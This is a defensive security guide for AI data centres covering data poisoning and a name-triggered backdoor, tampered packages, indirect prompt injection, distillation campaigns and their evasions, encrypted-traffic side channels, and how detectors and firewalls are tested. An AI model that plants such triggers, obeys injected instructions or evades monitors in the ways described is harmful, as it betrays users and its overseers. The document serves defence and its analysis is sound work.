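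Testing a new dataset by itself can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the second model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

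They explain that the poisoned lists alone give the model no reason to connect German with the name rather than the task, since every example has both. The clean lists show the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the likely cause.

This result complicates the NSA's advice to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. That may work for some attacks, but here it switched the backdoor on. Testers should train a small model on the whole mixture they plan to use. They could still miss a backdoor if their test prompts don't contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

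Hu and colleagues conclude that a model's security depends partly on where its training data came from. If a source later turns out to be bad, staff can use a lineage record to find every item from it and every model trained on those items, although the record can't reveal a hidden trigger. Guo and Tomlinson want this chain of custody to extend from the data's arrival to its influence on the weights. Staff can easily record which datasets went into each training run, but it is hard to measure the influence of a single document.

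### Model files that run code

A downloaded model can do harm as soon as someone loads it, because some file formats let a model file include program code that runs on loading. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* reports that people were still uploading such files to popular sharing platforms in 2025 without setting off the platforms' security checks. Guo and Tomlinson describe a significant rise in incidents with malicious models on platforms such as Hugging Face. Neither source counts the files, so the risk of a typical download is unknown.

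NCSC-NZ recommends model formats that contain only weights and can't run code, and finds they rarely have significant drawbacks. An operator should also refuse installation scripts that come with a model, since these can run code whatever the format of the weights.

Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, which antivirus software may not scan. Another program has to reassemble the pieces before they can run. Compressing the model or training it further may destroy them, but often reduces its quality somewhat. These measures do not rule out a backdoor in the model's behaviour, which a file with only weights can contain as easily as any other file.

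### The tampered LiteLLM packages

On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two tampered versions of the LiteLLM gateway, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the PyPI registry. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the company ran on its own code. LiteLLM's developers believe that attackers had tampered with Trivy and used it to steal the login for publishing packages.

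The packages searched a machine for provider keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted what they found, and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked official but wasn't. FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) that the malware could spread through Kubernetes clusters. PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC.

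PyPI's own checksum would not have helped, because PyPI computes it from whatever file it receives. Three other precautions would have:

- **Fixed versions.** LiteLLM's official container image lists the exact version of each package it uses, and it escaped. People who asked for the latest version during those 40 minutes got the malware, as did some who installed other software that depends on LiteLLM.
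- **Comparison with the source code.** The malicious code was in the packages but not in LiteLLM's public code repository.
- **Waiting.** Anyone who installed only packages that were at least a day old would never have received these.

Comparison with the source code would be less reliable against the October 2026 intruder, who had the owner's rights over LiteLLM's code and could have changed the repository too.

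LiteLLM has since published checksums for the versions it examined, and it signs its container images. It recommends getting the public key for verifying those signatures from a specific commit, identified by its hash. An attacker who took over the repository could add a new key, but couldn't change the one in that commit without changing the hash.

### From quarantine to production

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the supply chain guidance in October 2025. Agencies from seven other countries, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), joined a revision in March 2026. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), quarantine and testing of data were among the main additions. Data goes first to dedicated, isolated systems, and staff move it to internal ones only after checking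 it. The same route suits models and packages:

1. **Fetch.** A quarantine server downloads the material from a listed source and records the address, time and checksum.
2. **Verify.** Staff or their tools compare the checksum with the publisher's, check the signature against a stored key, and look up whether the source's domain has changed hands.
3. **Scan.** Tools search for malware, code in model files, and odd or duplicate data.
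4. **Test.** Staff install the package or load the model on a machine with no outbound connections and no real keys. Any attempt to contact an outside address needs an explanation.
5. **Approve.** A person enters the exact version and checksum in a register of approved material. Guo and Tomlinson also want a person to give final approval before a model goes into production.
6. **Copy.** A management server moves the approved files to the internal store.
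7. **Use.** Production servers read only from that store, can't change its contents, and check each file's checksum again when they load it.

The invented site can turn the management server that downloads software into its quarantine server. This server handles the most suspicious files on the site, so it should no longer be allowed to log in to the 44 gateway, inference, training and storage servers. One of the other management servers collects approved files from it. This removes 44 permitted pairs of hosts and adds one, so the total falls from 1,035 to 992. The internal store can be on the storage servers, which the training and inference servers are already allowed to read.

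Holding new packages for longer reduces the risk of installing a tampered one but delays security fixes. If the site copied new packages at a fixed time each night, it would have had a 40 in 1,440 chance, or 2.8%, of picking up a tampered LiteLLM package. Waiting a week would have removed that risk, but attackers exploited the LiteLLM flaw of April 2026 within days, so a week-long hold could have delivered the fix too late. A sensible rule is to hold ordinary updates for a week and let a named person release an urgent fix sooner, after comparing it with the source code. The quarantine server should also check every day whether the registry has withdrawn any package already in the store.

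### What to do when many checksums fail

Checksums are easy to compute, but reviewing the items that fail takes work. Suppose the invented site downloads 1 million listed web items and 3% of them, or 30,000, fail the check. Nearly all of these fail because of harmless edits, such as a resized picture or a corrected spelling mistake, but 300 are poisoned. Suppose also that a reviewer needs 30 seconds per item, costs $40 an hour and never rejects a harmless item.

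| Choice | Cost of review | Harmless items lost | Poisoned items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the failures | None | 0 | 300 |
| Drop all 30,000 | None | 29,700 | 0 |
| Review all, catching 90% of the poison | 250 hours, $10,000 | 0 | 30 |
| Review all, catching 10% of the poison | 250 hours, $10,000 | 0 | 270 |

Reviewing saves 29,700 items at about 34 cents each. Its safety depends on how well reviewers recognise poison. Crude gibberish is easy to spot, but the lists of numbers in *Homeopathic Learning* look entirely normal, so 10% might be optimistic for them. The 270 items left in that case are more than the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues, though 250 is only a rough guide for other kinds of data.

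Dropping all the failures is the better default, since losing 3% of a large dataset rarely matters much unless the losses are concentrated in scarce data. If 3,000 of the failed items were the site's only texts in a small language, reviewing just those would take 25 hours and cost $1,000.

The assumed 3% is realistic only for a fairly new list. Carlini and colleagues checked a set of 3.3 million images five years after its first download. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums, so 62% of the available images had changed. At that rate, 620,000 of the site's million items would fail, and reviewing them would take almost 5,200 hours. Downloading the items soon after the list appears and keeping a copy takes much less work.

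Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to a picture, would reduce the number of failures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes such a check.

### Warning signs

Most of the signs below have innocent explanations, so they are reasons to stop and look, not proof of an attack.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new checksum for the same version | The publisher rebuilt the file | Keep using the old copy and ask the publisher through another channel |
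| A new signing key | A planned replacement | Look for an announcement signed with the old key |
| A package version that isn't in the source repository | The publisher hasn't uploaded the source yet | Wait until it appears, then compare |
| A model from a bare numerical address | A colleague's test server | Refuse it unless staff can identify the server |
| A domain with a new owner | The sale of a company | Stop fetching and recheck everything fetched since the sale |

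Bare IP addresses are especially suspect because strangers have used them to load models onto open Ollama servers. When a domain changes owner, the change is easy to miss because the name stays the same and the outbound proxy keeps allowing it. The new owner can also get a valid encryption certificate. Staff should regularly check the registration of every domain on the allowlist and remove domains they no longer use.

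### Content that a model fetches while answering

A web page that a model looks up during a conversation may have changed a minute ago, so there is usually no earlier checksum to compare it with. The site's encryption certificate shows which domain sent the page but not who wrote the text, and even a respected newspaper's page may include comments from anyone.

The main danger is indirect prompt injection, in which a model treats part of the text it is reading as an instruction. For example, a web page could contain a command for an agent to send its user's files to a certain address. NCSC-NZ advises treating everything from the web as untrusted. Classifiers can search the text for hidden instructions before the model reads it, but they will miss some.

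Limiting what the model can do after it reads outside text is therefore safer. Hu and colleagues recommend isolated environments, minimal permissions, lists of allowed commands and human confirmation of risky actions. They propose these measures against backdoors, but the same limits apply whether a bad command comes from the training data or a web page.

Company documents are easier to protect because they change less often. The operator can put them through quarantine, have each author sign revisions, and let the model read only approved copies. An urgent correction may then reach the model a few hours late.

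For everything else, the operator can at least record what the model read. If a tenth of the invented site's 2 million daily requests each led the model to read three documents, recording the source, time and checksum in 200 bytes per document would take up 120 MB a day. When a document turns out to be malicious, staff can use these records to find every answer that used it. To see what the document contained at the time, they also need a saved copy.

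Tool results need the same caution, even when the tool belongs to the company. A support agent that looks up a complaint in the company's own database reads text that a customer wrote. The database should record who wrote each entry, so the agent's software can apply the limits for outside text even though the connection is internal.

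## Detecting hostile traffic

To detect attacks that arrive over permitted connections, staff need records of what happens on those connections and a way to find a few hostile events among millions of harmless ones.

### What to record

| Record | Where to make it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Firewalls between zones, outbound proxy | Both addresses, port, time, amount of data | Content, and traffic inside a zone |
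| Name lookups | The site's DNS resolver | Which machine looked up which name | Connections to bare numerical addresses |
| Requests | Gateway | Account, model, question, answer, tokens | What an intruder does outside the gateway program |
| Processes | Every server | Which program started which, and with what commands | Code inside a program that is already running, RDMA traffic |
| Accelerator use | GPU monitoring | Load and memory use of each job | The purpose of a calculation |

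Encryption hides the content of a connection, but a firewall can still record which machine connected to which, when, and how much data passed. The gateway has to decrypt requests to answer them, so it is the natural place to record requests and answers. Each server records its own processes, so encrypting traffic doesn't affect those records.

Every record misses some things. The miners in the intrusions that Microsoft described ran on CPUs, so GPU readings would have looked normal. Container software can also corrupt a log without anyone noticing. Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that the standard way of connecting a container to the network replaces every visitor's address with the container system's own, so every log entry shows the same wrong source. They avoided this by giving the container direct access to the host's network.

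An intruder with administrator rights can delete a server's own logs, so each server should immediately send its records to a separate machine that the other servers can't log in to. Guo and Tomlinson say that traditional audits rely on snapshots, which suit AI sites poorly because their models and data change so often. They call for automatic logging wherever data moves, without slowing the computation.

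### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 200 of the invented site's 2 million daily requests are hostile and that a detector flags 90% of them. It also flags some harmless requests, and the share of harmless requests it flags is its false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the detector raises 180 correct alerts and 19,998 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. In general,

share of alerts that are real = *hd* / (*hd* + *nf*)

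where *h* is the number of hostile requests, *d* the share of them that the detector catches, *n* the number of harmless requests and *f* the false positive rate. The last column of the table assumes that a person needs two minutes per alert.

| False positive rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,178 | 180 | 0.9% | 673 hours |
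| 0.1% | 2,180 | 180 | 8% | 73 hours |
| 0.01% | 380 | 180 | 47% | 13 hours |
| 0.001% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 7 hours |

Catching more of the attacks barely raises the share of alerts that are real. A detector that caught all 200 hostile requests at a 1% false positive rate would raise that share from 0.9% to 1.0%. When attacks are rare, the share depends far more on the false positive rate, and a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" is almost no help in predicting how many alerts will be worth reading.

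Very low false positive rates are also hard to prove. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore requires at least 30,000 harmless requests, and they have to resemble the site's own traffic.

### Known signatures

A signature is a recognisable feature of a known attack, such as an address, a file's checksum or a phrase in a request. Microsoft published the addresses, domain names and file checksums from the three intrusions. Staff at the invented site could search their connection records for that list in minutes, and could find a months-old intrusion if they had kept the records. False positives should be rare, because the site has no reason to contact an intruder's server.

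Signatures can only detect attacks that someone has seen before. One of the programs in the LiteLLM intrusion was missing from VirusTotal, a widely used database of suspicious files. Small changes also defeat narrow signatures. The Kestra intruders renamed their miner, which is enough to hide it from a search for its name but not from one for its checksum. The LiteLLM intruders used a public service that turns any numerical address into a domain name, which helped them avoid lists of suspicious domains.

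Broader signatures can catch new attacks. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy searched each request for features that many attacks share, including embedded code, command-line special characters, unexpected web addresses and file paths that lead out of the intended folder. It detected the credential-stealing program, which matched no single known flaw at the time.

The same search would work much less well on a busy gateway, because a language model's customers paste code and web addresses into their questions all day. At the invented site, the search belongs on the management functions and on fields that should never contain code, such as model names.

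### Unusual order or rate of requests

An application that uses a model usually sends the same kinds of request in the same order. A stranger who finds an open Ollama server often lists the models, sends a tiny test question and then tries to download something. Each request is harmless on its own, so the detector has to group requests by visitor and look at their order.

How a detector groups requests affects what it can find. Elzer and colleagues grouped requests from the same address and program into one session, which ended after 30 minutes without a request. But visitors to their decoys were active over six to eight days on average, so a detector that discarded each session when it ended would analyze only fragments of such a visit.

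A sudden change in volume is easy to spot but hard to interpret. A customer who goes from 100 requests a day to 5,000 may have had an API key stolen or may have launched a product. Attackers can also stay below any fixed limit once they know roughly where it is.

Training traffic is more regular, so a training server that reads a whole checkpoint in the middle of a run stands out. But a job that restarts after a hardware failure also has to read its last checkpoint, and Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. The detector should check the scheduler's records for a restart and raise an alert only if it finds none.

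### New behaviour on a server

A gateway has little reason to do anything but pass requests on, so if it starts a shell (a program that runs typed commands), something is probably wrong. Microsoft describes this as the earliest valuable sign in the LiteLLM intrusion, because the gateway program started all the intruders' later commands, directly or indirectly. Several signs in the table come from searches Microsoft published for finding similar intrusions.

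| Sign | What it may mean | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway program starts a shell or download tool | An intruder is running commands | Maintenance |
| A command reads the settings of a container's main program | Theft of keys and passwords | Debugging |
| A server contacts a bare numerical address or a new domain | Download of further tools, or theft | A new provider |
| A server keeps looking up long, random-looking names | Contact with a controller through DNS | Some security software |
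| A new login key appears in a service account | A way back in for the intruder | A new administrator |
| A command allows writing to low-level processor settings | Tuning for mining | Performance tests |

Outbound rules make the third sign much more useful. At the hypothetical site, 46 of the 60 hosts are not allowed to open outside connections, so any attempt by one of them warrants an alert. The same alert would be useless for the 12 workstations, which contact new websites all day.

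Process records miss an intruder who never starts a new process. The first suspicious event on the RAGFlow server was its own web software fetching an outside address, which appeared in the network records but started no new process. Kestra, by contrast, runs workflows that may start shells as part of their normal work, so alerting on every shell would produce more alerts than staff could handle. Watching for specific actions, such as a workflow opening the Docker socket, works better there.

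### Combining signals

Microsoft's searches often require several signs at once. One looks for a command that contains a text-search tool, a target such as the gateway's settings, and a word such as "password". Microsoft is also more confident in a match if the gateway program started the command, the command touched secrets, and the server then contacted an outside address.

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of hostile requests with a 1% false positive rate. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires both to flag a request catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the attacks and flags 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless requests. Compared with using one detector, the site gets 362 alerts a day instead of 20,178, and 45% of them are real instead of 0.9%, but it misses 18 more attacks a day.

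Detectors are rarely independent. Suppose both tend to flag long requests that contain code, so that a harmless request flagged by one has a 30% chance of being flagged by the other. The combined false positive rate is then 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%, thirty times what it would be if the detectors were independent. The site gets about 6,000 false alerts a day, and fewer than 3% of all alerts are real.

A second alert adds almost no evidence if it describes the same event as the first. For example, "The gateway started Python" and "suspicious Python command" may both come from the same log line. Alerts from different sources, such as process and firewall records, are more likely to be independent, but a software update can still trigger both. Staff should run both detectors on ordinary traffic and count how often they flag the same harmless event, rather than multiply their false-alarm rates.

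### Judging accounts instead of requests

Several weak alerts about one account can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the invented site has 20,000 accounts with 100 requests a day each, and 10 of them send 20 hostile requests each. With the detector that has a 1% false positive rate, a harmless account gets one alert a day on average and a hostile one gets about 19. If staff look only at accounts with at least 10 alerts in a day, they will find practically all 10 attackers. Across the whole site, a harmless account would reach that limit by chance about once every two years.

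In practice, harmless accounts differ, and a security company that checks its own code with the model may spend all day sending requests that look hostile. If 20 customers did such work, staff would have 30 accounts to review, 10 of them hostile, which is still a far higher share than one alert in a hundred. Staff could also record the reason for each of the 20 and raise those customers' limits.

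Attackers can respond by spreading their requests across many accounts. If they sent one hostile request from each of 200 accounts, no account would come near the limit, and staff would have to look for something the accounts have in common.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a copy of a model on its answers, is the clearest example of an attack that can be detected only by looking across accounts. Developers commonly distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed.

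By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic had found five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic's report from that month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. That period may overlap with the February report's, so the totals can't simply be added.

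| Developer, according to Anthropic | Month of report | Exchanges | What the copier wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | Training material for its Qwen models |

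Anthropic's February report describes the patterns that exposed the campaigns. A prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst looks innocent on its own, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular companies using IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

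The copiers tried to hide these patterns. Moonshot used several types of account. Resellers of access ran large networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at a time, and mixed copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

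The invented site could use the same approach on a small scale. If 200 accounts each sent 100 requests a day on one subject, they would make up 1% of the traffic, and none would send more than the average customer. A program that grouped prompts by wording would find a cluster of 20,000 prompts. The staff could then check whether the accounts shared payment cards, registration dates or network addresses. A popular prompt template from the internet would produce a similar cluster, so wording alone doesn't justify a ban.

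In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the data are reasoning tokens, the working a model writes before its answer. Copiers may still be collecting ordinary answers at the old rate.

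The reasoning is worth protecting because it makes better training material. A report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn by 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, gives Anthropic's own comparison. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, and one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. The same report describes three kinds of defence:

- Restrictions on the reasoning itself. New accounts, for instance, can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, which copiers had done to coax the reasoning out.
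- A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, which blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language.
- Tighter limits for accounts that keep trying, and charges for blocked requests.

Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. That is low for a system in daily use, but at the hypothetical site the classifier could still block up to 2,000 harmless requests a day, and under Anthropic's policy customers would pay for them. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. At 10 requests a minute, an account could still collect 1,200 answers in two hours.

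The claimed reduction in copying deserves some caution, because Anthropic can count only the copying it recognises. If some copiers have learned to pass as ordinary customers, the measured total would fall even though their copying continued. However, the company admits to real costs, including meaningful revenue lost by declining to sell trillions of tokens, which makes it more credible that the defences are working.

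### Classifiers for injected instructions

Indirect prompt injections reach the model through documents that it reads for an innocent user, so there may be no suspicious account to find. Microsoft (2025) uses several defences against these injections, including a classifier called Prompt Shields that tries to detect them.

If a tenth of the invented site's requests led the model to read three documents each, the classifier would check 600,000 documents a day. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag 600. The system can leave out a flagged document and let the model answer from the other two, so a false positive would make one answer slightly worse. Staff would then need to review only repeated flags from the same source. Leaving out a document is riskier when the user asked about that specific document, such as a contract.

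Prompt injection detectors will always flag some harmless texts, such as security articles that quote injections and software manuals, which are full of instructions. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* acknowledges that detectors sometimes block legitimate actions and advises designers to assume that some attacks will get through. It gives no detection rates, so operators would have to measure them on their own documents.

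The same guidance recommends monitoring an agent's actions as well as its inputs. "Plan drift detection" compares the agent's steps with its task. If a user asks for a summary of a complaint and the agent starts emailing files, the system can stop it even if the classifier didn't flag the complaint. This probably works best for narrow tasks. Almost any action could be part of a vague task, such as sorting out a week's correspondence, so limits on the agent's permissions matter more for those tasks.

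### Decoys and planted credentials as alarms

A decoy inside a site should get no requests, whereas one on the open internet gets hundreds a day from strangers. This makes an internal decoy one of the few detectors that largely avoid the base-rate problem. The main false alarms come from the operator's own inventory scans, which staff can list in advance, and from misconfigured programs.

Suppose a site has 8 storage servers and adds 3 decoys that look like them. An intruder on a training server who tries all 11 in random order has a 27% chance of reaching a decoy on the first attempt and a 66% chance within three. The firewall has to let the training servers connect to the decoys, or the intruder will notice that some servers never answer, though the refused attempt would still be logged. A careful intruder can avoid the decoys by reading the training server's settings, which contain the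 address of the real storage.

Planted credentials cover part of that gap. Staff put a false provider key or database password among the real ones, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. The LiteLLM intruders copied everything in the gateway's settings that looked like a secret, so they would have taken a false key too. Hammouchi and Lenzini designed their planted credentials so that each could be linked to its first use, which shows both that a theft took place and where the thief found the credential.

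A decoy credential triggers an alarm only when the thief tries it, which may be weeks after the theft or never, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nobody has broken in. Searching outbound traffic for the text of the decoy credential could reveal a theft sooner, but it would have missed the LiteLLM intruders, who encoded their data before sending it.

### New networks and attackers who adapt

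Detectors that learn from recorded traffic usually do worse on a network they haven't seen, because they learned what is normal on the old one. A detector trained on office traffic may flag the traffic bursts of a training job as an attack. Detectors also tend to do worse once attackers can see which attempts fail and change their methods, as the distillers did when they asked for reasoning in translation.

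Small declines matter a lot when attacks are rare. Suppose the hypothetical site buys a detector that, in the vendor's tests, catches 90% of attacks with a 0.01% false positive rate.

| What changes at the site | Alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 380 | 47% |
| Attackers adapt, and the detector catches only 45% | 290 | 31% |
| The false positive rate rises to 0.1% | 2,180 | 8% |
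| Both | 2,090 | 4% |

The second row is the most dangerous in practice. A manager may see the drop in alerts as an improvement, even though the site is missing 110 attacks a day instead of 20.

An operator should test a new detector on the site's own traffic for a few weeks before relying on it, and recount its false alarms after each large change in software or customers. Detectors that depend on fixed facts about the site transfer better between sites. For example, a rule that storage servers never contact the internet needs no training, and an attacker can evade it only by finding another route.

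### What encrypted conversations reveal

Outsiders can use these methods on a site's own users. When a model sends its answer token by token, common web encryption hides the text but not the length of each message. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used this leak to read encrypted answers from AI assistants.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could tell the topic of an encrypted conversation with a language model. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages that carried the answers, and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training. On a scale where 100% means perfect separation of the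 topic from the rest, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models.

The paper also projects that if only one conversation in 10,001 were about the topic, an eavesdropper could catch up to 20% of the target conversations with no false positives, for the same number of models. That would be alarming for dissidents or patients, since an internet provider or a government could pick them out of ordinary traffic.

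The projection is based on little evidence, as McDonald and Bar Or partly acknowledge. For several models, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would produce that drop. Even with no false alarms in 2,300, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 0.13%, or 13 for each target conversation in the traffic. The variety of real traffic could also make the attack harder. But the classifiers improved with more data, and an eavesdropper who watched one person over many conversations would have much more evidence.

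Providers have adopted several fixes. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that OpenAI, and later Microsoft, began adding random text of varying length to each message. It also reports that Mistral made a similar change and xAI deployed protections. McDonald and Bar Or tested three methods, choosing models on which the methods worked relatively badly.

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Cost |
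|---|---|---|---|
| Random text in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Answers appear in larger steps |
| False messages in between | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft considers the risk no longer practical after its fix, even though these gains look small. The rarity of the target conversations can explain why. One model in the study scored 93.4% without any fix, but if only one conversation in 10,000 is a target, an eavesdropper trying to catch 10% of the targets would find that only 2.3% of alarms were correct. A model can therefore score high in a balanced test and still be nearly useless for finding such rare conversations.

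For the invented site, larger messages are the best choice. The site produces a billion tokens a day, so adding an average of 100 bytes of random text to each token would increase outbound traffic by 100 GB a day and make a low limit on outbound volume impossible. Sending 50 tokens per message reduces both the traffic and the leak. Two Google models that sent about 55 tokens at a time were among the hardest to eavesdrop on, although another model that sent nearly 18 at a time still leaked some information.

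### The privacy cost of stored prompts

Many of the methods above need stored prompts, which contain medical questions, business plans and passwords that users have pasted in by mistake. Guo and Tomlinson list European and Californian privacy law and US patient data rules among the laws that may apply to an AI data centre. A site therefore has reasons to delete prompts as well as to keep them.

The main drawback of keeping the text longer is that a thief could take more of it. At the invented site, keeping it for 30 days puts 60 million conversations at risk, and keeping it for a year puts 730 million at risk. Storage is a smaller concern. If questions are as long as answers, the site produces about 8 GB of text a day, or 3 TB a year, which fits on one disk.

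European law requires operators to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose, but it sets no specific number of days. Records kept for different purposes can therefore have different limits. The periods below are a reasonable starting point for the invented site, assuming each request's record takes about 200 bytes, excluding text.

| Record | Size a day | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
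| Connections, name lookups, processes | Depends on the site | 1 year | Some intrusions stay hidden for months |
| Account, time and token count of each request | 0.4 GB | 1 year | Slow copying, stolen keys |
| Questions and answers | 8 GB | 30 days | Investigating recent alerts |
| Conversations linked to an alert | Small | Until the case closes | Evidence |

A one-year retention period would have been long enough to cover both the first ShadowRay campaign and the leaked LiteLLM master key. A thirty-day period is harder to justify because it would be too short to reconstruct a copying campaign that began in the spring. However, most of the evidence for such a campaign would come from records of which accounts were active and when, which the site keeps for longer.

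The site can also keep a similarity hash of each prompt after deleting the text. Unlike an ordinary checksum, a similarity hash gives similar codes to similar texts, so the site can still detect 20,000 variations of one prompt. Hashing doesn't make the data anonymous, since someone who guesses a prompt can compute its hash and look for a match.

Encrypting each day's text with its own key makes deletion more reliable. After 30 days, staff destroy that day's key, and every copy becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups. Until then, opening a conversation should require a reason and leave an entry in a separate log, because employees as well as intruders can misuse prompts.

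Records that contain no text also need careful handling. *Whisper Leak* shows that message sizes and timing can indicate the topic of a conversation, so a log of every packet's size is more sensitive than it looks. Most of the methods here need only the total amount of data per connection, so the site doesn't need to keep packet-level details for them.

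## Testing the separation and responding when it fails

People complain when a firewall rule blocks their work, but a rule that allows too much can go unnoticed for months because everything keeps working. Staff therefore have to search for unwanted permissions.

### Trying the forbidden connections

The most direct test is to attempt every connection that the rules forbid. After the changes to its gateway and quarantine servers, the invented site permits connections between 992 of its 3,540 pairs of hosts, so every attempt between the other 2,548 should fail. A test program on each host can try all 65,535 TCP ports on the other 59 hosts, including unlisted ports on hosts that it may contact. If all the hosts run the test at once, it takes a little over an hour, about as long as the inventory scan from outside.

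The results are easy to misread. A reply of "connection refused" often comes from the destination, which means that the packet got past the firewall and reached a port where no program was listening. The connection will work as soon as someone starts a program that listens there. No reply may mean that the firewall dropped the packet, or only that the destination was off. Recording packets at the destination and counting a test as passed only if nothing arrives is safer. Staff should also try the 992 permitted pairs, because a test machine with a loose cable would pass every test of the forbidden pairs.

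An ordinary scan misses some routes:

- RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system, so it needs its own test program. If two tenants have 12 training servers each, another 2 × 12 × 12 = 288 pairs should fail on the accelerator network.
- IPv6 often has separate firewall rules, so staff have to repeat the test over it.
- Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) can't normally run a scanner. A tester can plug a laptop into one controller's switch port and try to reach the others.

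Large sites can't easily test every pair of hosts, since 10,000 hosts make about 100 million pairs. If 3,000 random pairs all passed, the share of open pairs would probably be below 0.1%, but that could still leave up to about 100,000 open pairs. A better approach is to test from every group of hosts to every other group, and to test each host that has an exception separately.

### Comparing the live rules with the approved table

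A program can export the rules from every firewall and switch, convert them into pairs of hosts and ports, and list where they differ from the approved table. This takes minutes and doesn't disturb a training job. The program can also find rules that permit traffic to a service that isn't running yet.

The comparison works only if traffic passes through those devices. It would miss a forgotten cable between two networks, or a container whose traffic bypasses the host's firewall, as Docker traffic does with ufw. Connection tests can find these paths, so a site needs both methods.

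### Why the rules drift

Temporary exceptions are an obvious cause, as when an engineer opens a connection for a weekend repair and forgets to close it. If a site granted one exception a week and staff forgot to remove one in ten, about five unwanted rules would build up each year. Giving every exception an expiry date that the firewall enforces prevents most of this buildup.

New services open new ports, sometimes on all of a machine's addresses by default. Copied configurations are harder to spot than new ports. An inference server built from a copy of a training server may keep the training server's network membership and storage password. A copied firewall configuration may still be in observe-only mode and block nothing.

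People forget management ports because they rarely use them. Some BMCs switch to the server's ordinary network port if their own port loses its connection, so a loose cable can put the BMC on the production network without anyone changing a rule.

### Planting a marker file

Staff can also test whether anyone would notice a theft over a permitted route, which blocking tests don't show. They plant a harmless, uniquely labeled file of random data next to the model weights, then copy it to a server that the company rents elsewhere. Random data can't be compressed, so the file's size stays predictable. Only one or two people should know the date of the test. The detection time runs from when the first byte leaves until a person acknowledges the alarm, because an unread alarm doesn't stop a theft.

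The size of the file determines what the test measures. The invented site normally sends 4 GB of answers a day and has a daily limit of 10.8 GB. An extra 1 GB stays well below the limit, so the test shows whether staff would notice a theft spread over 400 days. An extra 8 GB would exceed the limit and test whether it works.

### A worked test

Suppose the invented site runs all these tests in one week, with these results:

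| Test | Coverage | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pairs | 2,548 of 2,548, all TCP ports | No packet arrives | 8 pairs open |
| Permitted pairs | 992 of 992 | All connect | All connect |
| Live rules | Every firewall and switch | No difference from the table | 1 extra rule |
| Outbound attempts | 46 hosts, 3 methods each | All 138 blocked, each with an alert within 15 minutes | All blocked, 114 alerts |
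| Marker file of 1 GB | 5 copies, sent in different ways | A person notices each within 24 hours | 4 noticed, the slowest after 9 hours |

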